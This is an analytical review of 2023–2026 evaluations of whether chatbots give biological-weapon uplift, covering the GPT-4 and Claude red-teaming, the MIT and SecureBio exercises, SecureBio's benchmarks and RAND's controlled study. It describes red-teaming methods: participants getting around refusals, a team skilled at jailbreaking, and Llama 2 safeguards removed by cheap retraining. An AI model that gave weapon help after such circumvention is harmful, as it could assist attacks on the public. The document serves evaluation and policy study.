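# How biosecurity nonprofits responded to chatbots in 2023: tests, reports and meetings

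## Chatbots, biosecurity groups and what counts as a test

In 2023 a handful of nonprofits that work to prevent biological attacks and laboratory accidents began working on language models, the AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. They wanted to know whether a chatbot, the product built on such a model, could help someone without scientific training misuse biology, and what governments and AI developers should do about it. A few asked the models questions and reported the answers. Most interviewed experts, held meetings, wrote reports and advised officials. These two kinds of work support very different claims, so it matters which kind each group did.

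OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and warned in its launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" despite efforts to make it refuse (OpenAI, 2022). A more capable model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Anthropic opened its own chatbot, Claude, to wider use on 14 March (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). Anthropic's *Claude 2* announced a stronger version with a public website, released on 11 July to users in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety and coding ability* (2023). Google had Bard, and Meta had a chat version of its LLaMA model.

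*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) describes the common worry that a chatbot could help someone who knows little biology learn which agents are dangerous and where to look for the means of obtaining them. The chatbot would gather scattered public information, explain it in plain language and answer follow-up questions. One objection is that search engines already offered the same information. Another is that chatbots invent false statements and present them convincingly, and novices are the least able to notice.

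Tacit knowledge is practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A scientist who lacks it may follow published instructions exactly and still fail. The experts whom Carter and colleagues consulted disagreed about how much of this skill a chatbot could supply and how much an attacker would need. The skill required can also change. Kuiken (2023) discussed "de-skilling", in which automation takes over procedures that once needed trained people, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, a briefing for the US Congress. He also gave the counter-argument that access to information does not imply the ability to turn it into harm.

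Biodesign tools, which are AI models that specialists use to design proteins and other biological parts, raise a separate concern. In 2023, using them still took a good deal of expertise.

### The groups and two bodies often confused with them

Four groups were prominent in this work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonpartisan security organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. Its biology team works with governments, industry and universities, and has put much of its effort into safeguards for the synthetic DNA trade. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research centre in Baltimore that studies epidemics and biological weapons and advises policymakers. SecureBio is a small nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with close ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank that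 advises the British government on extreme risks, including those from biology and AI.

RAND is also a nonprofit, but it is a general research institute that works on subjects from defence to education, and biology is a small part of its work. Gryphon Scientific specialised in biosafety and biosecurity, but it was a consulting company. The distinction between these organisations and the four groups affects the count, because a trial by RAND shows that a nonprofit tested a chatbot, but not whether any biosecurity nonprofit did. In practice there was some contact between the different kinds of organisation, as a Gryphon employee and staff at Google DeepMind both commented on NTI's report before it came out.

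### What the AI developers had already done

The groups did not start from nothing, because two AI developers had already brought in experts and published some of what they found.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to red-team it, which means deliberately trying to get harmful help from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, reports that it recruited more than 50 experts and lists thirteen main fields of expertise, including biological risk. The card mentions internal testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, and Gaulkin (2023) discussed the card in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, published on 30 March.

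The experts worked on early versions of GPT-4, including one with minimal safeguards (the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests). They explored whether it could supply information that someone would need to build nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. They also compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions they had chosen. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded from this that a key risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert could follow.

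Many of GPT-4's answers, however, were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained errors, and longer answers were more likely to have errors. The testers could not get the model to devise new biochemical substances. OpenAI said that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to build a weapon, and that the red team had not tried to estimate how likely such misuse was.

The comparison with search engines is probably weak evidence. The testers picked the questions themselves. The card's section on weapons gives neither the number of questions nor the average time saved, and it does not separate biology from the other three fields. Gaulkin wrote that no rigorous testing had compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. OpenAI also acknowledged that most testers had advanced degrees or industry experience, and the time a specialist saves may differ a good deal from the time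 a beginner would save.

Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announced voluntary commitments by AI developers that included security testing for biological risks. The company reported spending more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. The work began with threat models: which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. The experts then questioned the model through a private interface without the monitoring that covered the public product.

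They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, rarely in most areas of biology but more often in some. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought serious risks might arrive within two or three years. It also reported that training changes and output filters together meaningfully reduced harmful answers.

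However, the comparison with the internet was a judgement. In the same post, Anthropic said it still wanted to run an experiment measuring the speed-up against a search engine. It also called for more independent groups, which would include biosecurity nonprofits, to do this kind of testing.

Outsiders could check little of either account because OpenAI published few examples from its weapons tests and Anthropic withheld the details as highly sensitive. Both were responding to the risk that spreading true information causes harm or helps someone to cause it, which specialists call an information hazard. Kuiken takes this definition from a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The precaution is reasonable, but it means readers have to take the most important findings on trust. A nonprofit that runs its own tests has the same problem.

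### Five grades of evidence

Testing a model means giving it questions or tasks by a stated procedure and judging the results against a criterion. Commentary means reports, meetings, testimony and advice that rest on expert opinion or on other people's tests. Commentary can be excellent, and a good report may help a minister more than a table of scores, but it cannot establish what a model does. Evidence about chatbots and biology falls into five grades, from weakest to strongest.

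*Opinion without model outputs* ranks lowest. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI systems, told Gaulkin that he was unsure whether research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such weapons. His remark is useful because it points to an assumption worth examining. But such opinions involve no measurement and may go out of date when the next model appears.

*Collected expert opinion* comes from interviews, surveys or workshops. NTI's report, for instance, drew on interviews with more than 30 people. Such collections show how far informed people agree and where they disagree, but not who is right. Experts may agree because they have all read the same two or three papers, and where they disagree over whether a chatbot adds much to a search engine, more interviews will not settle the question.

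In an *informal trial*, somebody asks a chatbot some questions and reports the answers. Researchers in several fields did this after ChatGPT appeared. One worrying answer shows that the model can produce it, but not how often it would do so or whether a novice would have known what to ask. A harmless answer proves even less. OpenAI warned at the launch that ChatGPT might claim not to know something and then answer correctly after a slight rewording. Informal trials usually fall short of the definition of a test because they lack a fixed procedure or a criterion. The students' exercise at MIT in 2023 was close to an informal trial. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described it as a qualitative classroom exercise.

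In a *structured trial without a control group*, testers fix the questions and the scoring rule in advance and treat every model alike. Such a trial can show that one model outscores another, or that new safeguards reduce the share of harmful answers. OpenAI built measurements of this kind for hate speech and for advice on self-harm and illegal acts. Anthropic developed some for biology but left the scores out of its public account. The developers' red-teaming as a whole falls between an informal and a structured trial, because the experts followed a plan but adjusted their questions as they went. A structured trial without a control group cannot show whether the answers make a difference, because a model may score well on questions that any search engine would have answered.

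Only a *controlled comparison*, in which some participants get the chatbot and a control group does the same task without it, tests whether the chatbot helps. RAND (2024) randomly gave some teams a language model plus the internet and others the internet alone, then had experts score the resulting plans. Without random assignment, the more capable teams might end up with the chatbot. The result still applies only to the models, task and people tested. When the task ends in a written plan, as RAND's did, the comparison also doesn't test tacit knowledge, because nobody has to make anything work in a laboratory.

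### Uplift

A controlled comparison measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the best means they would otherwise have. For most purposes in 2023 those other means were the internet, so:

uplift = score with model and internet − score with internet only

Uplift can't be calculated from the chatbot team's score alone. In an invented example, a team with a chatbot and the internet gets 40% of the steps in a task right, and a comparable team with only the internet gets 35%, so the uplift is 5 percentage points. If a report says only that "the chatbot got 40% right", the internet-only score might have been 35%, 40% or 45%, which would make the uplift 5 points, zero or minus 5. A negative figure is quite possible, since a confident wrong answer can send a beginner in the wrong direction.

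The same 5 points can also look larger or smaller depending on how someone reports them. They are an improvement of about 14% over the internet-only score, which sounds more alarming. On a twenty-step task, they amount to getting eight steps right instead of seven, and two teams could easily differ by that much through luck. So a comparison needs enough teams to tell a real gap from chance.

The choice of score matters too. OpenAI's testers measured time, but a chatbot might save hours without improving the finished work. Counting correct steps can also mislead, because in much of biology one wrong step ruins the rest.

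A model can therefore provide uplift without being dangerous. Anthropic later reported a small controlled study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in which novices with the model did somewhat better than participants without one, but the best plan from anyone who had used the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

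## The MIT and SecureBio exercises of June and October 2023

In 2023 MIT hosted two exercises in which people asked language models how someone might cause a pandemic. The first was a one-hour class, and the paper on it came out in June. The second was a hackathon, and its paper came out in October. People from SecureBio helped write both papers. Neither exercise had a comparison group that used only the internet, so neither could measure uplift.

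### An hour in the classroom

Soice and colleagues described a session of the MIT course Safeguarding the Future in which students without scientific training investigated whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. The students and some instructors split into three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences sat out. Each group shared one computer and could use GPT-4 (up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The only data were the reports each group gave after an hour on what it had found and how much work it had taken to get answers.

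The groups learned of four agents that might cause a pandemic and, in outline, how scientists produce such agents. They also learned where to read about the methods and how to look for materials and skilled help. The chatbots answered most questions readily. Two groups met occasional refusals and got around them, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have made most of the same suggestions, though the chatbots overlooked a requirement that makes one of the agents harder to produce. The researchers concluded that the training meant to make models refuse such requests was inadequate.

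The authors acknowledged that their method was not a rigorous experiment. They had not registered a plan in advance, repeated the same prompts or kept full records, and the only replication was the use of three separate groups. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through the whole process of reliably causing a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour. They attributed this more to the public's limited knowledge of which agents would work than to weak models or good safeguards.

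In their abstract, Soice and colleagues went further, writing that language models will make agents of this kind widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little laboratory experience. An hour of questions cannot support that claim, because nobody did any laboratory work and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a method. The researchers thought this mattered little because the published instructions are already so detailed. But this reasoning leaves out the problem of tacit knowledge, and if the published instructions are that good, it is less clear what the chatbot adds.

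The students were also unusual novices. They had already heard experts discuss biological risk, and the paper describes them as highly intelligent. The exercise could therefore overstate what a typical novice would learn from a chatbot in an hour, but it could also understate what a determined person would learn, since that person would spend far more time.

### The hackathon

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) focused on open-weight models. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and repair the safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, other people can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Within two days of Meta's release of Llama 2, versions of a small Llama 2 model without the safeguards were circulating online.

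The researchers wanted to know what would happen if a future developer built a model with very reliable safeguards and then published its parameters. No such model existed, so they needed a stand-in. Existing models sometimes answered dangerous questions they should have refused, but they usually refused when the user announced a wish to kill people. The researchers reasoned that if participants made only openly malicious requests, an existing model would respond roughly as a well-guarded future model would to any dangerous request.

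The researchers recruited 17 people through professional networks in and around MIT, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played a would-be attacker who was open about his aims, and tried to work out how to obtain a particular virus that the researchers thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Participants put their requests to two versions of Llama 2 side by side, one with Meta's safeguards and one that other developers had retrained to answer anything. They could use either answer to frame their next question, and could search the web for papers that the models mentioned. They spent one to three hours on the task.

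This time, Gopal and colleagues set a criterion for success. They privately mapped several routes to the virus, listed the key information each step required, and compared the participants' chat logs with the list. They did not publish the list or the full logs because they considered both hazardous. Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to ask only openly malicious questions.

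The guarded version almost always refused, while the unguarded version nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one participant found the unguarded version much more useful. No participant collected everything needed for any of the routes, although one came very close. Several learned that the task would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. The models also invented references and facts, which wasted much of the participants' time.

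When participants missed a key piece of information, the authors asked the unguarded version for it, and it could supply the answer each time. In their own tests, it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore false answers, which is a lot to expect of a novice. These follow-up tests show that the model contained the information, but not that a beginner would have got it out.

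### What each design measured

The classroom exercise had no comparison group, so it can show at most that certain answers were available to a group of bright students. It cannot clearly show which answers came from chatbots, because the students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, and Soice and colleagues kept no detailed record that would separate the two sources.

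The hackathon comes closer to a structured trial, since it had a fixed task and a scoring list. It also had a comparison, but between two versions of the same model:

effect of safeguards = information from the unguarded version − information from the guarded version

The number of items that safeguards hold back can be far from the uplift. Suppose, as an invented example, that the list has ten items, and participants get six from the unguarded version and one from the guarded version. The safeguards have then held back five items. If people with only a search engine would have found the same six, the uplift is zero. If they would have found only two of those six, it is four. The hackathon's results fit either case equally well.

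Even the comparison that Gopal and colleagues did make has problems. The unguarded version not only lacked safeguards but had also been given extra training on virology papers. They wrote that this training did not appreciably improve the model, but they published no comparison to show it. Participants also stated their bad intentions throughout, so the guarded version was bound to look very safe. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that it had the same capabilities and would reveal them to someone who worked hard enough. Meta's safeguards therefore probably held back less in practice than the exercise suggests, because the exercise used them to imitate much better ones.

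The hackathon does support a narrower claim, that safeguards on an open-weight model are cheap to remove. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of the version without safeguards at about $200, compared with about $5 million of computing to train Llama 2. The point still applies to newer models. Reflection, an AI developer, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is for Beam as Reflection trained it, and anyone who downloads the parameters can try to train the refusals away.

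### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came from a defender of open-weight models who writes under the name 1a3orn. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn looked up every source on biological risk cited in one policy paper and set two conditions for evidence of danger. The model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and a lack of information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty is in obtaining materials or producing the weapon, a model that answers questions helps very little.

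1a3orn complained that Soice and colleagues had not even mentioned the first condition, and reported that a handful of searches turned up most of the alarming material from the classroom. This was only an informal trial by one critic, who presented the result as a personal belief, but Soice and colleagues were responsible for making the comparison and had not done so.

Gopal and colleagues did discuss this. They accepted that public sources contained enough to map several routes, which is how they had written their own list. But they argued that people routinely ask language models for things they could have looked up, because a model simplifies the material and saves them from reading many separate pages. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior", they wrote. 1a3orn responded by rewriting the passage with Google search in place of language models and printed journals in place of the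 internet, which turned it into a case against search engines. The criticism is fair, because the argument needs some estimate of how much easier a model makes things, but it doesn't show that the amount is small.

1a3orn also argued that studies like these would give the same result whatever the facts were. That seems a little unfair to the hackathon, because the unguarded version might have proved useless, and that would have been clear from the logs. But the hackathon could not have shown that the model was no better than a search engine, which is what many defenders of open-weight models would have predicted.

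A commenter called Stuart raised similar points in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). Stuart objected that the authors had supplied the right question whenever participants got stuck, and that nobody had to do anything in the real world. Stuart also argued that detailed instructions do not give people the ability to follow them, and that even teaching children to make scrambled eggs takes a lot of practice.

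One of the paper's authors replied that its central claim was not that Llama 2 helped more than a search engine. The author thought this likely but was "quite uncertain", since the model could also mislead people, and said that a controlled study like the one RAND was running could help answer the question. The worry was about future models, which would make fewer mistakes. The author also feared that a few hours with an unguarded model might persuade more people to attempt an attack. The author admitted that the paper had not distinguished clearly enough between current and future models, and said the team was revising it. The abstract of the November version mentions "more capable future models". Stuart then asked what purpose a small study of a current model without a control group served if the claim was about future ones.

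In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one of the hackathon paper's authors agreed that a control group with a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not establish that current open-weight models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. The team held the event anyway because policymakers and other outsiders find the point about non-experts less clear when it rests only on what specialists believe. The hackathon is therefore probably best described as a demonstration.

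People who repeat a paper's results can easily lose its distinction between present and future. Neither exercise found that AI is putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of any malicious actor, though Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote that a glance at the headlines gives that impression.

A SecureBio employee wrote in the same comments that a version of the hackathon with a control group would be very welcome, but asked critics to remember that people in this field often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws passed on the strength of secret information must be above reproach in the reasoning it does publish, and suggested that it invite trusted opponents to collaborate and pay them for their time. That advice seems sensible whichever side is right about the models.

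Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, paid for the hackathon, and 1a3orn noted that it had given SecureBio about $1.4 million and had funded several of the groups whose policy papers warned about open-weight models. 1a3orn was unsure whether the foundation had been unlucky in how its grantees designed their studies or had wanted support for a ban and got it. Someone who worked at another organisation with the foundation's funding replied that, with one exception, it had never asked them to work on anything in particular. Another commenter pointed out that Gopal and colleagues had not proposed a ban. They wanted developers who publish their models' parameters to be liable for any resulting catastrophes and to insure against them.

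Not every supporter of open-weight models argued that current ones were too weak to help. One called the claim that AI is no use for making such weapons "ultimately a losing argument", because AI was becoming more helpful with many kinds of work. This commenter wanted evidence that models help more with weapons than with other things. Another participant thought the better comparison was whether they help attackers more than defenders. Neither MIT exercise could address these questions, and a control group would not have been enough to settle them.

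### Whose tests these were

The classroom exercise is best described as an MIT exercise with SecureBio and SecureDNA authors. It was part of an MIT course, and five people wrote it up. Two of them, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, listed both SecureBio and the MIT Media Laboratory among their affiliations, and the other three were at MIT or Harvard. Esvelt, who conceived the study and drafted the paper with some help from GPT-4, also belonged to the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Better screening was one of the paper's recommendations. The author who replied to 1a3orn called the hackathon paper "the second SecureBio paper", which makes the classroom paper the first and gives SecureBio rather too much credit for it.

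The hackathon was a joint project of SecureBio and MIT, but it is a clearer case than the June exercise of a biosecurity nonprofit's own people testing a language model. Seven of the paper's nine authors listed SecureBio as an affiliation, and the other two were at the MIT Media Laboratory. The event took place at MIT, whose ethics board exempted the study from full review. Neither paper lists an affiliation with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

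### SecureBio's tests since 2023

SecureBio later made testing a large part of its work. Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, developed it with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Many questions include photographs or microscope images, and typical ones ask what went wrong with an experiment. The test covers methods that could be used for good or bad purposes and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

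This test is an attempt to measure tacit knowledge, which the 2023 exercises did not cover. It can do so only partly, because a model has to recognise a correct answer and nobody has to carry it out in a laboratory.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the scores as 43.8% for a frontier model and 22.1% for human experts, with a warning about the limitations of such tests. The marking helps explain the experts' low score. A question may have several correct answers, and the model or person must select all of them and nothing else. If every question had five statements to accept or reject, and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time with independent errors, the chance of getting a whole question right would be 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22%. Someone who was right 85% of the time on each statement would score about 44%. So a score twice as high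 can reflect a fairly modest advantage on each judgement, and an expert who scores 22% may know the subject quite well.

Scores have risen since. SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and recorded 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored all the experts. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The comparison with experts is imperfect because they often answered only some of the questions, chosen to suit their field.

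The group has built several related tests and keeps most of them private. One covers general molecular biology and another covers work on especially worrying human pathogens. A third, World Class Biology, requires written answers to 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. In two more, the model uses software tools to carry out a task, such as a stage of designing a protein.

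Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in the safety documents for major releases, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the group's work in 2025. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* lists the virology test among the three most common public tests in such documents. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers and has government contracts in the United States and the European Union.

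The developers' own reports give some idea of how they use the results. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, includes SecureBio's molecular biology test. The model scored about the same as the human experts' median of 33.0%, well below the 56.2% that SecureBio recorded for GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *SecureBio*, a third-party summary of the company's evaluations, lists the virology test and a set of longer virology tasks that SecureBio helped develop. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026), OpenAI treats its latest version of GPT-5.6 Sol as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and has therefore applied extra safeguards. OpenAI makes this classification itself, and SecureBio's scores alone do not determine it.

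Testing before release is now more thorough than the MIT exercises were. SecureBio had a week's access to two versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's content filters switched off. In addition to the question sets, three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the model. They found that it usually answered dangerous questions with general points and withheld practical detail. They thought this probably limited the model's value to novices, but that it might still help experienced people by pointing out promising directions and obstacles. Some refusals also contained part of the answer. The team did not systematically test how well the safeguards would withstand a determined user.

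The worry about experts is a change from 2023, when both MIT papers were mainly about people without training. However, it is based on the judgement of three specialists, not on measurements of what experts achieve with the model.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the hackathon's comparison. SecureBio tested the version OpenAI planned to release alongside a variant of it that had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI supplied both versions, and nobody added virology training to one of them, so the difference is easier to attribute to the safeguards. On a task that measured whether a model could get past the safety checks on DNA orders, the release version refused outright, while the unguarded variant set a new record, mostly with a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested refusals separately. The model refused 66%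 of high-risk requests and answered 99% of harmless ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests.

Refusals also complicate the scores. According to SecureBio, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions in the test on human pathogens. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a model can score low on questions it could have answered correctly, but if they leave refusals out, they compare models on different questions. This is one reason SecureBio asks developers for versions without safeguards.

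SecureBio's close work with developers raises a question about its independence that did not arise with a classroom of students. Under its published rules for assessments, SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, discloses this, and never makes payment depend on the results. Companies see a report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some questions private to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared. *Latest from the FMF* lists the virology test among the grant projects of the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, remains a funder too. SecureBio's rules partly meet 1a3orn's requests, though outsiders still cannot inspect most of the questions.

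SecureBio now helps developers carry out one of the 2023 proposals. Soice and colleagues had suggested removing dangerous publications from models' training data, and estimated that these made up less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Mueller and Donoughe reported that in 2025 SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous topics for this kind of filtering, and that the lists influenced the design of several leading models.

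None of the question sets measures uplift. *ABC-Bench* (2026), the paper on one of SecureBio's computer-based tests, recommends precisely specified human baselines so that readers can tell what a new model adds to the status quo. But such a baseline usually compares experts working without the model to the model working without people. A model could beat every expert and still be little use to a beginner who asks the wrong question or cannot carry out the answer. AI Frontiers warned, partly because of the virology scores, that AI systems risk "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". That goes further than this evidence allows, since no amateur took part in the comparison. Mueller and Donoughe were more careful and called the link between test scores and real-world risk "an open question".

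## Trials that compared a chatbot with the internet alone

Unlike the MIT exercises, RAND's summer 2023 study included teams that used only the internet, so it could in principle measure how much a chatbot helped beyond that. Researchers have since run larger comparisons, and two from 2026 had rather different results depending on whether novices answered questions or did laboratory work.

### RAND's red-team study

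Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 45 researchers, in 15 teams of three, to play attackers planning a large biological attack. RAND wrote four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. The main comparison covered 12 teams, three for each scenario. One of the three had only the internet, one also had chatbot A, and one also had chatbot B. RAND assigned the teams at random and never named the chatbots, which this report calls A and B.

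Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to write a plan. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models, so the participants were not novices like the MIT students.

Eight experts judged the plans, four on biology and four on security, using a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored again. RAND combined the two kinds of score as follows:

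viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both counts gets 3.0 overall, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets only about 2.2. This seems sensible, because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

| Scenario | Internet only | Chatbot A and internet | Chatbot B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
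| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight chatbot teams' plans scored an average of 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than the average for the internet-only teams. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time, so the result was far from statistically significant. No plan reached 7, the start of RAND's "satisfactory" band.

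Three additional teams worked on scenario 3 with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND added the third, whose members were skilled at getting around refusals, after seeing the main teams struggle. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, RAND concluded from the chat logs and interviews that this team owed its score mainly to careful reading of published research. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team beat the best main team by only 0.13.

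The interviews suggest why the chatbots helped so little. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. Chatbot B gave more information, but its users had to check it. One team was pleased with the information it got from chatbot B but received the lowest score of the main twelve. RAND did not test any model without safeguards, so its result cannot separate the limits of the models' knowledge from the effect of their safeguards.

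RAND paid for the study from gifts and its own income, and AI developers provided secure access to the models. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting company, helped design and run the study and supplied 18 of the 45 team members. Two of the eight judges came from RAND and two from Gryphon. Mouton and colleagues did not state whether the judges knew which teams had used a chatbot.

### What twelve teams could detect

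Team scores varied a good deal for reasons that had nothing to do with chatbots. For example, the internet-only team in scenario 4 was the only one of the 15 to spend the first page of its plan disputing the premise, and it got the lowest score in its group. The group had only four teams, so one low score could move the average quite a lot.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. The standard error measures how far the difference between two group averages would typically stray from the truth by luck. For 4 teams against 8, assuming the same spread in both groups, it is:

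standard error = SD × √(1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 0.61 SD

Researchers usually want a study to have at least an 80% chance of finding a real effect, which they call 80% power. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the usual threshold for significance plus another 0.84 so that the result passes it four times out of five.

smallest effect with 80% power = 2.8 × 0.61 SD ≈ 1.7 SD

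The threshold of 1.96 applies to large samples. With 12 teams, it is about 2.2, and the smallest effect rises to about 1.9 SD. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 SD large.

One standard deviation in RAND's published scores is about 0.9 points, so chatbots would have had to add roughly 1.5 to 1.7 points for the study to have a good chance of detecting an effect. That would have raised the average plan's score from about 3.5 to more than 5, or from "significant flaws" to "several modest flaws" on RAND's scale. A moderate improvement in the plans would probably have gone undetected.

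Mouton and colleagues were more optimistic and wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. But 1.0 is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have counted as significant. If chatbots truly added 1.0 point, the observed gap would be too small to count about half the time. They also estimated that detecting a gap of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Based on their published scores, it seems that a gap that size would need about 16 times as many teams to count as significant, and about 33 times as many, or close to 400, for 80% power.

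The 95% confidence interval for the effect of chatbots on viability runs from a decrease of about 1.25 points to an increase of about 0.8. An increase of 0.8 would be an improvement of nearly a quarter on the internet-only average, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that chatbots have no effect.

The failure of every plan is a separate finding, and it has the same weakness. Eleven teams had a chatbot, counting the three additional ones, and none wrote a satisfactory plan. If the teams are treated as alike, zero successes in eleven attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. The internet-only teams failed too, which suggests that the task was very hard in 80 hours per person, with or without a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues pointed out that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in a global terrorism database had used a biological weapon. (They gave this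 as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.02%.)

The researchers acknowledged most of these limits, including the small sample, the differences between teams and the restriction to planning, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Yet their key findings also state that planning such an attack was beyond what the chatbots of summer 2023 could assist with, and the data are too limited to support that conclusion.

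### From the October report to the January report

RAND published the study in two parts, and people who read only one could form opposite impressions depending on which they read. The preliminary report of 16 October 2023 described the design and gave examples of worrying conversations, but the comparison between teams was not ready. In a newsletter the next day, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), RAND wrote that chatbots could produce "concerning outputs" that might assist in planning an attack, but that nobody yet knew whether this went beyond what was already online.

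RAND's final report, published on 25 January 2024, added the scores. It included some of the same conversations, but Mouton and colleagues now called them "unfortunate outputs" that generally mirrored information on the internet. By then, RAND had compared the chatbots with the internet alone and checked the worst answers against public sources.

RAND's publicity changed more than the evidence did. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND's newsletter for the final report, said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". It mentioned the researchers' view that continuing research would be important as the technology developed, but left out the small sample.

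The RAND study got a fairly warm reception on the forums where people had argued about the MIT exercises. Before any results were out, one commenter liked that the teams had weeks to work and that some had only the internet. In January, another reader publicised the finding, partly because they had earlier helped to spread more alarming claims. A third took the finding as considerable evidence that current chatbots gave no real help with any part of weapons development, but conceded that RAND had not tested this directly.

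Matthew Walsh (2024) was more critical in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. He thought RAND had overstated its conclusion, since the teams only wrote plans. He also objected that RAND had not named the chatbots, which prevents anyone from comparing the result with later models. RAND withheld the names because it did not want single examples to mislead people about any one product. That protects the developers' reputations but leaves everyone else less informed. Walsh also wanted to know why the plans had failed, because two plans with the same low score might have different flaws, and those flaws could suggest where to put defences.

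He wrote that with many more participants, the same difference in scores could have been significant. But in RAND's study the difference went against the chatbots, so a larger study with the same gap would have found that chatbots made plans worse. The better objection is that 12 teams are too few to show whether chatbots made plans better or worse.

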